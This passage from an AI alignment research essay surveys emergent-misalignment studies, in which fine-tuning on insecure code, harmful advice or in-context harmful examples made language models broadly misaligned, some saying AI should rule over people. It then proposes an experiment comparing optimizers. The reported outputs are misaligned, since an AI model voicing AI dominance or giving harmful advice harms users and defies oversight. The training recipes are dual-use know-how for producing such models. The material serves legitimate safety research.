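Best-of-N therefore generalizes through the reward model. Suppose the reward model learned to favour confident answers from human comparisons in which those answers were usually correct. On an unfamiliar subject, best-of-N will pick the most confident response, even if it is false. A policy trained with PPO on the same scores might or might not extend this preference to that subject.

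### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The clearest evidence about these biases in language models comes from a case in which they worked against alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and in some of them it said that AI should rule over people. Experts who were surveyed had failed to predict the result.

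Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect more reliably in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Models with as few as half a billion weights became broadly misaligned, and a single rank-one adapter, the smallest possible LoRA, was enough to cause this.

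A model can fit such data in at least two ways: it can learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before, or it can become harmful in general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training tends to produce the second solution. To compare the two, they obtained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's behaviour outside medicine close to the original.

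The general solution achieved a slightly lower training loss and was more robust to perturbation. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made general harmfulness an important distinction. Because the general solution had the lower loss, ordinary optimization explains part of the preference for it, and only the rest is implicit bias in the strict sense.

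None of these advantages obviously depends on backpropagation. They are properties of the pretrained network and the landscape around it, which any optimizer would encounter. ES selects for solutions that survive noise, so it might select for general misalignment even more strongly than gradient descent does. However, the experiment's perturbations weren't ES updates, so this prediction still needs testing.

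In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) found the same broadening without updating any weights, by putting narrow examples of harmful answers into the prompt. Three frontier models gave broadly misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time after 64 examples, and up to 58% after 256. The result suggests that much of the tendency exists before fine-tuning begins, although prompts and fine-tuning may work through different mechanisms, and all three models had already been trained with gradient descent.

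Reinforcement learning can also cause the effect. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers. So training on the model's own responses, which helps prevent forgetting, doesn't by itself prevent this kind of generalization.

These findings count against the idea that gradient descent inherently favours benign solutions. A model's tendency to generalize can spread bad conduct to new subjects as well as good. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Soligo and colleagues show one way to influence this without changing gradient descent. Adding a KL penalty on prompts outside the training task was enough to switch the model from the general solution to the narrow one. The usual RLHF KL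 penalty is computed only on training prompts, so it does not guarantee the same control over behaviour elsewhere.

### The comparison that has not been made

No published study seems to have trained the same model on the same preferences with and without gradients, reached equal reward both ways, and then tested how safely the model behaves on prompts outside the training set. The comparisons of ES with GRPO measured general knowledge, instruction following and similar abilities. EvoPref's safety test overlapped with its training. The work on emergent misalignment used gradient descent or no training.

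A variant of the medical-advice experiments could test whether the optimizer affects how behaviour spreads beyond the training prompts. A reward model would score how harmful each medical answer is, and GRPO and ES would train separate copies of the same model until the copies reached the same score. The trained models would then answer questions about unrelated subjects. If the pretrained network determines how the behaviour spreads, they should give misaligned answers at similar rates. A consistent difference would suggest that the optimizer affects the spread. Repeating the comparison with a KL penalty on non-medical prompts would show whether the penalty matters more than the choice of optimizer.

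The test would need many runs. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With three runs per method, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone, so even a true gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 20 runs per method, that standard deviation falls to about 3 points.
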